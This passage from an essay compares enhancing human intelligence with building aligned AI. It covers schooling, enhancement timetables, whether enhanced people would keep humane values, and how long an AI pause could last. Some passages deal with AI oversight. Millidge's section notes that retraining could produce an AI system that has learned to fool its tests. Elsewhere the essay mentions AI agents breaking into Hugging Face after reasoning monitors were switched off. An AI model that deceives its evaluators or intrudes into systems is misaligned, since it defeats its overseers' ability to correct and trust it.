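*Whole brain emulation*, the technical name for uploading, would go much further, but scientists would first have to scan a human brain in great detail. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. A wiring diagram also leaves out slow changes inside neurons, which scientists understand poorly and Benson-Tilsen considers necessary for real thinking. A commenter on his *Overview* cited a prediction market that gave emulation a 48% chance by 2039, but another replied that such markets are weak evidence about anything more than a year away. Benson-Tilsen also warns that a partial success could be a dangerous advance towards AGI, so a halt would have to cover some of this research.

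### Education and tools for thinking

Schooling has better evidence behind it than any of the biological methods. In 2018, the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education raised IQ scores by one to five points. That is about as much as most couples could expect from embryo selection. It is less clear whether schooling improves general intelligence or only some of the skills the tests measure, and no one expects the gains to continue indefinitely with more years of school. Adding iodine to salt and removing lead from the environment also help children, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that removing lead would raise the highest levels of ability much.

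Better methods can raise what people achieve without changing their brains. Benson-Tilsen cites mathematical proof, the printing press and Git, a system that lets many programmers work on the same software. Algebraic notation lets schoolchildren solve problems that once occupied professional mathematicians. But he is pessimistic about finding many more such methods quickly. People cannot observe thinking directly, so it is hard to identify what a good thinker does and teach it to others. *FAQ*, an essay on weaker forms of enhancement, adds that it is hard to find good reason to think a method will raise general intelligence.

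His pessimism may be excessive for alignment, which has had far less time than mathematics to develop good methods. But the printing press took centuries to have its full effect, and a new method of reasoning about AI might also spread slowly. AI assistants are spreading much faster, but people who rely on them for the hard parts of the reasoning are delegating it, and they then face the problems of checking work they didn't do themselves.

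### The timetable

Millidge expects the genetic technology to take 15 to 30 years to reach wide use. The children would need at least another 20 years to grow up, and then more time to solve any particular problem. He estimates 40 to 50 years in all, or until roughly 2066 to 2076.

His estimate is for a programme that would spend a trillion dollars a year, about as much as goes into data centres, to create ten million people a year at $100,000 each. This would require artificial wombs, and as far as he knows nobody has yet used one to take an animal from fertilisation to birth. A programme to produce a few thousand alignment researchers could rely on ordinary pregnancies and might start sooner. A gene-editing entrepreneur has guessed that it will be possible to create "supergeniuses" in five to eight years. A commenter on *New cause area*, a 2026 proposal to fund this work, allows 20 to 25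 years between an enhanced child's birth and a career in research.

| Method | Years until it is ready | Years until the people can contribute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection with present scores | 0 | 20–25 | 20–25 |
| Strong genetic enhancement, hopeful guess | 5–8 | 20–25 | 25–33 |
| Strong genetic enhancement on a mass scale | 15–30 | 20 or more | 40–50 |
| Enhancement of adults | Unknown | About 10 | Unknown |

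The ten-year figure for adults comes from a discussion of Benson-Tilsen's survey, where one participant pointed out that a person who suddenly became much more intelligent would still have to master a new field. The same objection applies to a popular idea for speeding up enhancement, in which modestly enhanced people would develop the next, stronger method. Each round would take a decade if the people enhanced were adults and a generation if they were children.

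More money could shorten the first stage, but the children would still need time to grow up, so even the hopeful guess is that the first highly enhanced researchers would arrive in the 2050s. Benson-Tilsen thinks there is probably enough time, and *New cause area* argues that bringing enhancement forward by ten years would reduce the risk from AI even if the whole process took 40 or 50 years. A researcher who spent several years on enhancement before moving to alignment doubts that there is time for even one generation, and he is probably right unless AI development is halted for a long time.

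### Whether higher IQ is what planning needs

The best evidence that very high ability matters comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971. He and his successors gave gifted children of about 13 a university entrance test and followed the high scorers for decades. In 2014, David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported on 1,650 people who had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning. About forty years after the test, the group had published 85 books and 7,572 refereed articles and secured 681 patents, and 4.1% of them had tenure at a major research university. In a separate group of 320 people who had scored in the top one in 10,000, 44% held doctorates, compared with about 2% of Americans. Even within the top 1%, the highest-scoring quarter later achieved more than the lowest-scoring quarter.

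These results count against the idea that extra intelligence stops being useful above some moderate level. But one in 10,000 is only about 3.7 standard deviations above average, far below Benson-Tilsen's target. The researchers also observed existing differences in ability rather than creating them, so ambition and encouragement may explain part of the success. Patents and publications are poor measures of whether someone can tell a sound plan from a persuasive one. Many of the people who misread the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in would probably do well on both measures.

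Benson-Tilsen wants people with wisdom, taste and philosophical ability, and he uses IQ as an imperfect but sufficient substitute because psychologists can measure it. If IQ has a linear relationship with judgement, with a correlation of r, people seven standard deviations above average in IQ will on average be 7r standard deviations above average in judgement. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 3.5 standard deviations, a level about one person in 4,300 reaches today, but with a correlation of 0.2 it is only 1.4, which about one person in twelve reaches.

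Nobody has a good test of philosophical judgement, so its correlation with intelligence is unknown. A closely related skill is avoiding *myside bias*, the tendency to evaluate evidence in favour of what one already believes. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed research on this bias in 2013 and found that more intelligent people were hardly less prone to it. Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced researchers largely because such people might notice when they were rationalising. The research gives little reason to expect this of people far more intelligent than those tested, though they might be different.

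*Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that unenhanced researchers, given a hundred years, would pick "a plausible-sounding non-solution" and kill everyone. One critic of enhancement asks why people could not correct such overconfidence by changing their beliefs and organisations. For example, a laboratory could pay independent teams to look for faults and refuse to proceed until they could find none. That would not supply a missing theory, but it could start next year. Parents could not select embryos for judgement, because nobody has collected the genetic data.

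Many people would work together on a plan for superintelligence, and researchers disagree about how much individual intelligence contributes to a group's performance. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues found that the average IQ of a group's members only weakly predicted its results, and that groups did better when members were good at reading each other's emotions and took turns speaking. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tried to replicate this in 2017 but found that members' IQs explained most of the difference in performance between groups. Other experiments suggest that more intelligent players cooperate more in repeated games where cheating benefits a player only in the short run. Such cooperation would help with agreements between laboratories or states.

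Expert ability helps little if the people in charge ignore it. On the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers who understood how cold weather affected its rubber seals recommended a delay. Their managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died.

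## Whether enhanced humans would keep humane values

Highly enhanced people might have the power to ignore good advice from everyone else, as the managers who overruled the *Challenger* engineers did, so their motives would matter as much as their judgement. They would start with human values, but Beren Millidge argues in a November 2025 essay that these are a poor starting point and that highly enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI.

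### Why Millidge thinks humans are harder to align

If a society created many people far more capable than everyone else, these people would soon do most of its science and run much of its economy. Everyone else would depend on their decisions. The unenhanced majority could slowly lose their influence or, at worst, their lives. People fear the same dangers from AI.

Researchers worry that AI systems may turn out to be selfish and deceptive, but they already know that humans can be. People want power, status and pleasure, and often pursue them in ways that harm others. Intelligent people can plan coups and betrayals while appearing loyal, and people who gain great wealth or power tend to behave worse over time.

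Millidge also thinks developers have far more control over AI than anyone has over a person. A developer can read a system's written reasoning and partly decode its internal states without the system noticing. Brain scans reveal much less, and people know when they are in a scanner. Developers also choose most of what an AI system learns from, whereas children find things out for themselves and may recognise a lesson as propaganda and conclude the opposite.

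If an AI system behaves badly, its developer can stop it, go back to an earlier version and train that one differently, as many times as necessary. Nobody can do anything similar with a person. Millidge admits that repeated retraining could produce a system that has merely learned to fool the tests. A developer can also make exact copies of a well-behaved system, while every enhanced child would be a new individual, and even clones would develop somewhat differently.

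People who design enhanced children would control little besides the genome, so they would need to know how genes affect character. Millidge considers predicting those effects at least as hard as predicting what an AI will learn from its training. They would also be much harder to study, because an experiment would mean creating a child and waiting about twenty years. If 10% of a cohort turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over, a society could execute them, imprison them for life or try to brainwash them, and he thinks any of these would lead towards dystopia.

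Millidge sees only one advantage in enhancement, which is that it would come late. Researchers would have decades to learn more about brains and character, and the birth of the first highly enhanced children would give everyone 10 to 20 years' warning. But if neuroscientists learned to read and edit brains as well as developers can read and edit AI systems, they could probably also upload people or build AGI by copying the brain's methods. He therefore sees few scenarios in which people could control enhanced humans well and would still need them.

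### Hänni's case for starting from humans

Kaarel Hänni wrote *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* in reply to Millidge. His central argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. An individual's values are a roughly smooth function of how that individual is made up.
2. Humans who grow up in today's societies have pretty good values.
3. Therefore, somewhat modified humans who grow up in somewhat modified societies will still have pretty good values.

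Hänni makes the same argument about humanity as a whole. He adds that people's idea of good values largely comes from the values humans happen to have, so a new mind made much as humans are made now has a decent chance of having good values. An AI system differs far more from a human, in both structure and upbringing, than such a mind would.

Much of his case concerns the society around enhanced people. They would grow up in ordinary families and work in existing universities, courts and parliaments. Voters and politicians would have better intuitions about millions of Einsteins than about millions of AI systems. Change would also be slow compared with human thought, so a government could respond to one generation before the next arrived.

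Biology would give unenhanced people some protection too. All humans need much the same environment, so a more capable group could not easily make the Earth uninhabitable for everyone else. AI systems would not be limited in this way. Enhanced people would also cost about as much to feed as anyone else, so Hänni expects a person of average intelligence to remain worth employing for a long time. The same laws would protect people of different abilities. For instance, a law that stopped a brilliant child from tricking her parents out of their property would also help protect other people's property.

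Hänni also expects enhancing humans to concentrate power less than building superintelligent AI would, because nobody would own the enhanced people and they would belong to many families and countries. By contrast, the laboratory that built the first superintelligence might control it alone.

His note deliberately lists only advantages, and he accepts that AI has some too and that both courses may be bad. He also values humanity's survival in a way that not everyone will share. He says it would be very bad if enhanced people formed their own state and killed all other humans, but the future would still be human, which he considers important.

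### Matching the points to the replies

Hänni and the people who commented on his note answer most of Millidge's points, though some of the answers work only under particular conditions.

| Millidge's point | Reply | How well the reply works |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are selfish | Most people strongly disapprove of killing and stealing | Well for ordinary people, less well for people nobody could punish |
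| Humans scheme | Other enhanced people would stop the schemers | Well if schemers are few |
| Power corrupts people | Many families and countries would share the power | Poorly for a small team writing the plan |
| Nobody knows how brains form values | People have long experience of raising children | Well for levels of ability that parents have seen before |
| Nobody can read a person's thoughts | None | Unanswered |
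| Nobody can pause, restore or retrain a person | Slow change gives society time to respond | Partly, since a response may come too late for people already born |
| Experiments take twenty years | The same delay limits how fast abilities can grow | Partly, since a fault could affect a whole generation before anyone noticed |
| Every enhanced person is different | They are unlikely to share the same fault | Well, unless the method of enhancement causes it |
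| Human values drift | Change that people endorse after reflection is usually good | Disputed |

People might still be able to align humans even if they cannot align AI with so many tools, contrary to Millidge's conclusion that they would have no hope. The difficulty also depends on how far a mind starts from good values. Parents cannot pause or copy their children, but most still raise people who would never commit murder. The tools also help only if developers use them, and OpenAI had switched off its monitors of the models' reasoning before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

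Millidge disputes the claim that humans start closer to humane values than AI does. He thinks the values people most want AI to have, such as selflessness and cooperation, are largely cultural and pass from one person to another through language. Language models learn from vast amounts of text, and he finds that they understand contemporary morality very well. But enhanced children would learn from the same culture, so this gives AI no advantage over them. Understanding morality is also different from caring about it, and the clever sociopaths Millidge worries about presumably understand it without caring.

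One commenter would accept a psychopath rate of 1% among enhanced people, because the other 99% could deal with them, and the psychopaths would also want alignment solved. This is reasonable for a large population, but a team of five would have about a 5% chance of including at least one psychopath, or 41% if the rate were 10%. The same commenter would feel comfortable leaving the future to about ten clones of himself, each two to four standard deviations healthier and more intelligent. He would edit different genes in each clone so that they did not all differ from him in the same way.

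Yudkowsky and Soares also have a fairly small group in mind. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes "a crack team" of genetically engineered geniuses who would guide the world through the creation of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think keeping such people trustworthy is manageable if the team members are visibly altruistic from the start, become more intelligent only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution. They also consider it reasonable to worry about a power grab.

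Nobody can observe altruism in an embryo, so in practice an institution would have to choose its team from enhanced adults. By then it would have decades of evidence about how each of them had treated others. This is an advantage over an AI system that is a few months old, but someone with exceptional self-control could have behaved well for decades to be chosen. The team would also hold far more power than Hänni assumes in the argument about dispersed power.

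### How far the smoothness premise reaches

One way to make the premise precise is to say that there is some number L such that, for any two minds,

difference in values ≤ L × difference in make-up.

A small enough change to a humane mind would then leave it humane. But nobody knows L, and if it is large, even a modest change could turn a kind person into a cold one. There is also no agreed way to measure the difference between two minds.

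The premise looks safest when a scientist changes a single gene variant. Most variants that affect intelligence have tiny effects, and millions of people already live with each version, which makes these common variants safer. However, the number of changed DNA letters is a poor measure of how much a person changes. In 1993, researchers described a Dutch family in which several men had a one-letter mutation in the gene for the enzyme monoamine oxidase A. The men had mild intellectual disability and were prone to aggressive outbursts, and some had committed arson or attempted rape.

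A person far more intelligent than anyone alive might carry only common genetic variants, but in a new combination. If IQ followed a normal distribution exactly, the world would now have about 260,000 people more than four standard deviations above average, 2,400 above five, eight above six, and probably nobody above seven. Psychologists could study the first group to see whether great intelligence affects character, but eight people would be too few to teach them much. Such a person would also have an unusual childhood, since a child who could outwit every adult she met might not learn from them as other children do. The smoothness argument depends on the assumption that upbringing also changes only somewhat.

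A commenter on Hänni's note suggests looking for changes in values among people alive today. If high intelligence makes values less stable, more intelligent children might change in stranger ways at puberty, and researchers could compare twins to find out. Such a study would be useful, but it would cover only the normal range of human intelligence.

An unedited brain emulation has nearly the same structure as the original person's brain, so if similar structure produces similar values, its values should be nearly the same. But it has no body, may run much faster than a brain, and can be copied thousands of times. It therefore loses most of the protections on Hänni's list, including shared bodily needs, the cost of raising each person and the slow pace of change. An editor could test hundreds of altered copies in a week and keep whichever solved the most problems, much like training an AI.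 The editor could also pause, copy and restore the emulation, powers that Millidge considers very valuable in AI, but using them on a person would raise serious ethical questions.

Sudden changes to an adult brain are risky for a similar reason. A proposal discussed under *Biological superintelligence* was to enhance only particularly moral and trustworthy people. Those choosing them would know only what they were like before the upgrade. One commenter found the proposal very reasonable, but warned that an upgrade might change a person more than any psychoactive drug.

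Enhanced people can reasonably be called "somewhat modified" as long as there are enough similar people to study and the enhanced still depend on everyone else. The available evidence suggests that there stop being enough similar people somewhere between four and six standard deviations above average intelligence. An emulation could stop depending on others much sooner, even if it were no more intelligent than the person it was copied from.

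Small changes in values can also add up over generations. Suppose that each generation's values differ from the last one's by one unit. After 25 generations, the total change will be 25 units if every change goes in the same direction, but typically only about five if the directions are random, because the typical total then grows with the square root of the number of changes. Repeated selection for intelligence would tend to push values in one direction if it had any consistent side effect on character. Each generation would also judge the next by its own slightly altered standards, so perhaps nobody would ever notice that the total change was large.

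Millidge thinks human values have already drifted without enhancement. People in earlier societies would consider many present-day values a terrible decline, though people today generally consider them progress. He sees no reason to treat future humans' values as correct by definition, unless one is willing to say the same about future AI systems. Hänni also denies that whatever values prevail are correct. If an AI replaced humanity and filled the universe with worthless molecular patterns, he says, this would not show that humanity had wanted them all along. But if people came to want the same patterns after learning more and reflecting carefully, making them would plausibly be right.

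Hänni's distinction is sound but hard to apply. A generation whose values had drifted because of a genetic side effect might sincerely believe it had improved them through reflection. Unenhanced people's values will also change over the same decades, so the relevant question is how much extra change enhancement would cause.

### Intelligence and cooperation

The best experiments on whether more intelligent people treat each other better come from economics. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) tested 792 university students, mostly in games played repeatedly with the same partner. The students first took a test of abstract reasoning. In the main experiment, the researchers put higher and lower scorers into separate sessions without telling them why.

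One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other earned 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner. The two groups cooperated about equally often at first. By the end, the higher scorers were cooperating 80–90% of the time, and the lower scorers about 40%.

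Proto and colleagues trace this gap mainly to mistakes in carrying out a strategy. Lower scorers were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, which immediately gained them two points but usually lost them more later. The higher scorers were no more generous; the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. When the chance of another round was only 50%, both groups mostly defected, except in one session of higher scorers.

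Intelligence therefore seems to have helped the students pursue their long-term interests, which coincided with their partners' interests. With a 75% chance of continuing after each round, a match lasts four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate can expect 192 points each. A player who always defects can expect only 125 if the partner responds by defecting in every later round, but 200 if the partner is too weak to retaliate and keeps cooperating. Highly enhanced people might be that much stronger than everyone else, and then self-interest would no longer give them a reason to cooperate.

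The experiment also involved students at one British university, who earned about £20 each. None of them was nearly as intelligent as the people Benson-Tilsen hopes for, and none could have gained lasting power over the others. The experiment is some evidence that moderately enhanced people would cooperate well among themselves, but little evidence of how they would treat people they did not need.

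### Genes for intelligence and genes for character

Selecting embryos for intelligence could also change their personality or mental health, because many gene variants affect several traits. Researchers measure this overlap with a *genetic correlation*, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means variants linked to more of one trait tend to be linked to more of the other.

Most of the known correlations with intelligence are small, and several are reassuring. *Splitting schizophrenia* reports genetic correlations with IQ of −0.22 for schizophrenia and −0.07 for bipolar disorder, so variants associated with higher IQ tend to go with slightly lower risks of both. *Genome-wide association study of positive and negative affect* found a correlation of −0.19 between general cognitive ability and negative emotions, and no clear correlation with positive ones. *Genome-wide association study of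 antisocial personality disorder diagnostic criteria* found that higher genetic risk for antisocial personality was associated with less education in a sample of 3,217 alcohol-dependent people. This is only indirect evidence about intelligence, and the sample was unusual.

The genetic link between intelligence and psychiatric disorders differs by type of cognitive ability. *Crystallized and fluid cognitive abilities have different genetic associations with neuropsychiatric disorders* separates the ability to solve unfamiliar problems (fluid ability) from accumulated knowledge (crystallised ability). Fluid ability had a negative genetic correlation with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, but crystallised ability had a positive one, between 0.11 and 0.15.

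Such small correlations could matter a great deal after strong selection. If two traits are equally heritable and genetic effects simply add up, raising one by *d* standard deviations moves the other by

shift = r × d,

where r is the genetic correlation. Selection that raised IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 points, would lower the underlying tendency to schizophrenia by 0.22 × 3.3, or about 0.7 standard deviations. If 1% of people now develop the condition, only about 0.1% would then do so. An equally large rise in crystallised ability, with a correlation of 0.13, would instead increase the rate to about 3%. The same selection pressure could therefore be protective or harmful depending on which tests the original studies had used.

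These figures are only illustrations, because the correlations, like the genetic scores for IQ, may not hold far above the ordinary range. They also concern psychiatric conditions rather than values, and most people with schizophrenia are not cruel. Nobody has measured the genetic correlation between intelligence and whatever traits lead a person to use power well.

Parents could try to select for kindness along with intelligence, but researchers know much less about its genetics. *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits* combined studies of 237,390 to 682,688 people, depending on the trait. It found 208 places in the genome associated with neuroticism (a tendency to worry and distress), but only three for agreeableness and two for conscientiousness. *Personality Genomics* reports that genetic associations with personality are similar across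 age groups, several Western regions, and people's ratings of themselves and others, with an average correlation of 0.86. None of these comparisons tested whether the associations hold among exceptionally intelligent people.

Better genetic knowledge would also be dangerous, because parents or governments could use it to make children obedient. A participant in the discussion of Hänni's note is probably in favour of adjusting personality within the ordinary human range, but he finds it more troubling than raising intelligence because it changes a child's values in ways nobody understands. A team of obedient geniuses might be the worst people to write a plan for superintelligence if they obeyed the wrong person.

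### Enhanced and unenhanced people

If only some families used enhancement, the rest of society could become a permanent lower class. Hänni agrees that people would have to deal with this problem, but he thinks two distinct classes are unlikely for at least a few generations. He expects a continuum of ability because the technology would spread gradually, parents would want different amounts of it, and the genes that scientists can use account for only about 20% of the variation in IQ. He admits that this argument needs numbers.

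The overlap in IQ between enhanced and unenhanced people depends on how strong the enhancement is. If enhanced children gained 7 IQ points on average and the spread stayed the same, a randomly chosen unenhanced person would still have a 37% chance of having a higher IQ than a randomly chosen enhanced one. If they gained 50 points, the chance would be less than 1%, though people with intermediate gains would fill some of the gap between the two groups.

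The participant guesses that strong genetic enhancement could eventually cost $5,000 to $25,000 per embryo, similar to the $8,000 to $20,000 he gives for IVF today. He favours public subsidies, but only as general vouchers, because he does not want governments to choose people's genes. Even at that price, wealthy families would probably use it first. Millidge expects enhanced people to put much of the wealth they create into producing more people like themselves, so an early lead could grow quickly.

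Knowing that abilities are unequal can damage trust even when the gap is small. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) had 100 people in Germany play the same prisoner's dilemma. Some could see their own score on a reasoning test and roughly how their partner had scored. When scores were visible, the higher scorer in a pair was about 12 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the first round, and the effect was stronger when the gap was larger. The lower scorers did not clearly change their behaviour and earned less as a result.

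In a second game, 170 people had to coordinate on one of two outcomes, each favouring a different player. When they knew the scores, higher scorers insisted more often on their preferred outcome. They did not get it more often, because the pairs coordinated less. When Lambrecht and colleagues made the outcomes more unequal for another 160 people, the higher scorers became more willing to give way.

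Enhanced and unenhanced people would usually know which they were, so the distrust in these games could also arise between them. But the players were strangers who could not talk to each other, while many enhanced people would have unenhanced parents and friends. Hänni expects these ties to connect most people through short chains of people who care about each other. The protection from these ties could weaken after several generations if enhanced people mostly married each other.

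### Whether humane values would be good enough

Even if enhanced people kept present human values perfectly, the result might not be good. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Magnus Vinding objects to the assumption that the future will be good if humans stay in control and bad if AI takes over. He is especially concerned with *s-risks*, risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, and thinks it is unclear whether human control reduces or increases them. He points to humanity's moral failings and to competition, which could lead people to cause enormous suffering without intending it.

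The treatment of animals shows why this is plausible. Humans kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, many of them after short lives in crowded sheds. Most people who buy the meat are kind to their families and would never torture an animal themselves. If small changes to a mind cause only small changes to its values, modest enhancement would tend to preserve this indifference along with the kindness. Hänni notices a similar weakness in how people treat each other. Most refuse to kill, but they do not regard shortening millions of lives by a day each as anything like killing. He thinks this is largely a failure of understanding, which greater intelligence might correct.

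Vinding cites Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering and gives a 52% probability that AGI under human control would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AGI. This is one person's judgement about humans who already have an AGI to carry out their wishes, so it does not directly apply to a world where people become more intelligent without building one. People in that world would have less power to create suffering on an astronomical scale, at least at first, and more time to change their minds about animals.

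Vinding's objection is still serious for anyone who wants enhanced humans to write a plan for superintelligence, because the plan could spread their moral blind spots much further. It is less of a reason to have AI systems write the plan instead, because a system that learned its values from human writing could have the same blind spots, and one that did not might care about neither humans nor animals.

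## The risks and costs of waiting for smarter humans

Even on the hopeful timetable, the first highly enhanced researchers would not start work until the 2050s. AI systems may rival the best human researchers long before then. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need, is doubling every four to four and a half months. At that rate, AI systems would progress from 16-hour tasks to projects that take a full working year (about 2,000 hours) in about two and a half years. The trend could slow, and a system that can finish long projects would not necessarily be a superintelligence.

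Forecasts of AGI itself vary much more. In July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median date of October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of prediction, gave a median of 2047. The institute set a demanding standard for AGI, which must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has also said that its median expert seems to be underestimating progress.

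Even the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI before 2050 (half of 80%). Anyone who wants enhanced humans to write the plan therefore needs AI development to be halted for decades, unless progress stalls on its own.

### How likely a long halt is to last

If a halt has the same chance *h* of collapsing every year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 25 years | Lasts 45 years |
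|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 88% | 80% |
| 1% | 90% | 78% | 64% |
| 3% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| 5% | 60% | 28% | 10% |

Strong genetic enhancement could produce researchers in about 25 years at the earliest, and the middle of Millidge's estimate for a mass programme is 45 years. For a halt to have a 90% chance of lasting 45 years, its chance of collapsing in any one year could be no more than about 0.23%.

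International bans can last that long. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has been in force since 1970, but North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Humanity survived that, but it might not survive even one successful violation of a ban on superintelligence.

The yearly risk might also fall over time as governments got used to inspections and stopped expecting each other to cheat, or rise as AI became cheaper to train. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of an interdisciplinary research group, proposes a "hardwired pause" in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. Governments would then phase out the older chips. They could enforce this because the supply chain depends on very few companies. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes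 the most advanced lithography machines, and it depends on mirrors from a single German supplier.

The group thinks such a pause could continue for a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Anyone violating it would now need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go well beyond current models. Suppose the number is 300,000 and better methods halve it every two years. A forbidden training run would then need about 9,400 chips after ten years, about 50 after 25 years, and less than one after 45. Inspectors could probably find 9,400 chips, but not 50. A pause long enough for human enhancement would therefore have to restrict research on training methods too, which is much harder to inspect than factory production.

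Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks the problem is harder than nuclear arms control, because AI training is far easier to hide than a missile silo. The largest training runs today may not be that easy to hide, but they would be if the number of chips they used fell as in this example.

States would also need a lasting reason to comply. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to model when a purely self-interested state would gain by pausing. In the model, pausing is the state's best choice once the potential harm from a misaligned superintelligence outweighs the benefit it expects from racing, which depends on how far ahead or behind it is. The paper assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe, based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes.

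This is encouraging for starting a halt when people are frightened, but less so for sustaining one. In a simplified version with no rival, a state should pause if the chance of catastrophe multiplied by its harm exceeds the expected gain from going ahead. If the chance is 15%, the harm has to be about seven times the gain. If decades of safety research persuaded governments that the chance was only 3%, the harm would have to be about 33 times the gain. Partial success in alignment could therefore end the halt before enhanced people had finished the work.

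### What companies and governments have proposed

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. It thought a real pause would require major companies in several countries to stop together, under rules that everyone could verify. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for AI models' capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to advance alignment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

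Amodei does not want training to stop. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* contrasts his proposal with a 2023 open letter that asked every laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He did not sign the letter, and says the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception.

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. In the same essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One of his reasons was that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified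 tasks about twice as fast as a year before. If so, a six-week delay now gives up as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then. The actual loss is somewhat smaller because smaller-scale research continues, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) points out.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any new frontier model before using it for research on improving AI capabilities. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After reading about the 14 days, he thought he should have written 85 instead of 50. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems need six more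 generations to reach a critical level. The waiting periods would then add only 84 days in total. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would add 12 to 18 months over six generations.

Governments have done less than the companies have asked for. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight, which no court can enforce. A few days earlier, US senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). An American law would not bind China, so Sanders also wants a treaty with China (Zee News, *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to 'hit the brakes' on AI*, 2026). Persuasion's *We Need an International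 Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* calls for a worldwide ban because no technical way to control such systems is in sight.

| Measure | Length | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days per model | Use of a new model to improve AI capabilities |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks | One model |
| Open letter of 2023 | At least six months | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
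| Amodei's hope | One or two years | Slower progress, without a stop |
| Hardwired pause | A decade or more | Training of new frontier models |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Unlimited | Advanced AI, the computers it needs and research on better algorithms |
| Sanders's bill | Permanent | Superintelligence, under American law |

Only the last two measures would clearly last long enough for human enhancement. The short ones could still help supporters of enhancement, because inspectors who had verified a two-year slowdown would be better prepared to verify a longer halt. A permanent ban creates a different problem for people who want to enhance humans before building superintelligence, because someone would eventually have to repeal it.

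### Bostrom's model of the best time to launch

The longer a halt lasts, the more people die of things that superintelligence might have cured. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the present number of deaths at 170,000 a day, which would come to about 2.8 billion over 45 years. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence if they care only about their own lives, and leaves out future generations.

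In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom has told critics that he does not mean a 97% risk is acceptable, only that life expectancy would break even there.

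His next model allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the present risk of catastrophe, and *r* the rate at which that risk declines. If people launch after *t* years, their expected remaining years of life are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁.

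The first part counts the years they can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies their chance of surviving until the launch, the chance that it succeeds, and the 1,400 years they would then gain. The best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. With a risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, for example, the best delay is 9.4 years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives results for many other combinations, including these:

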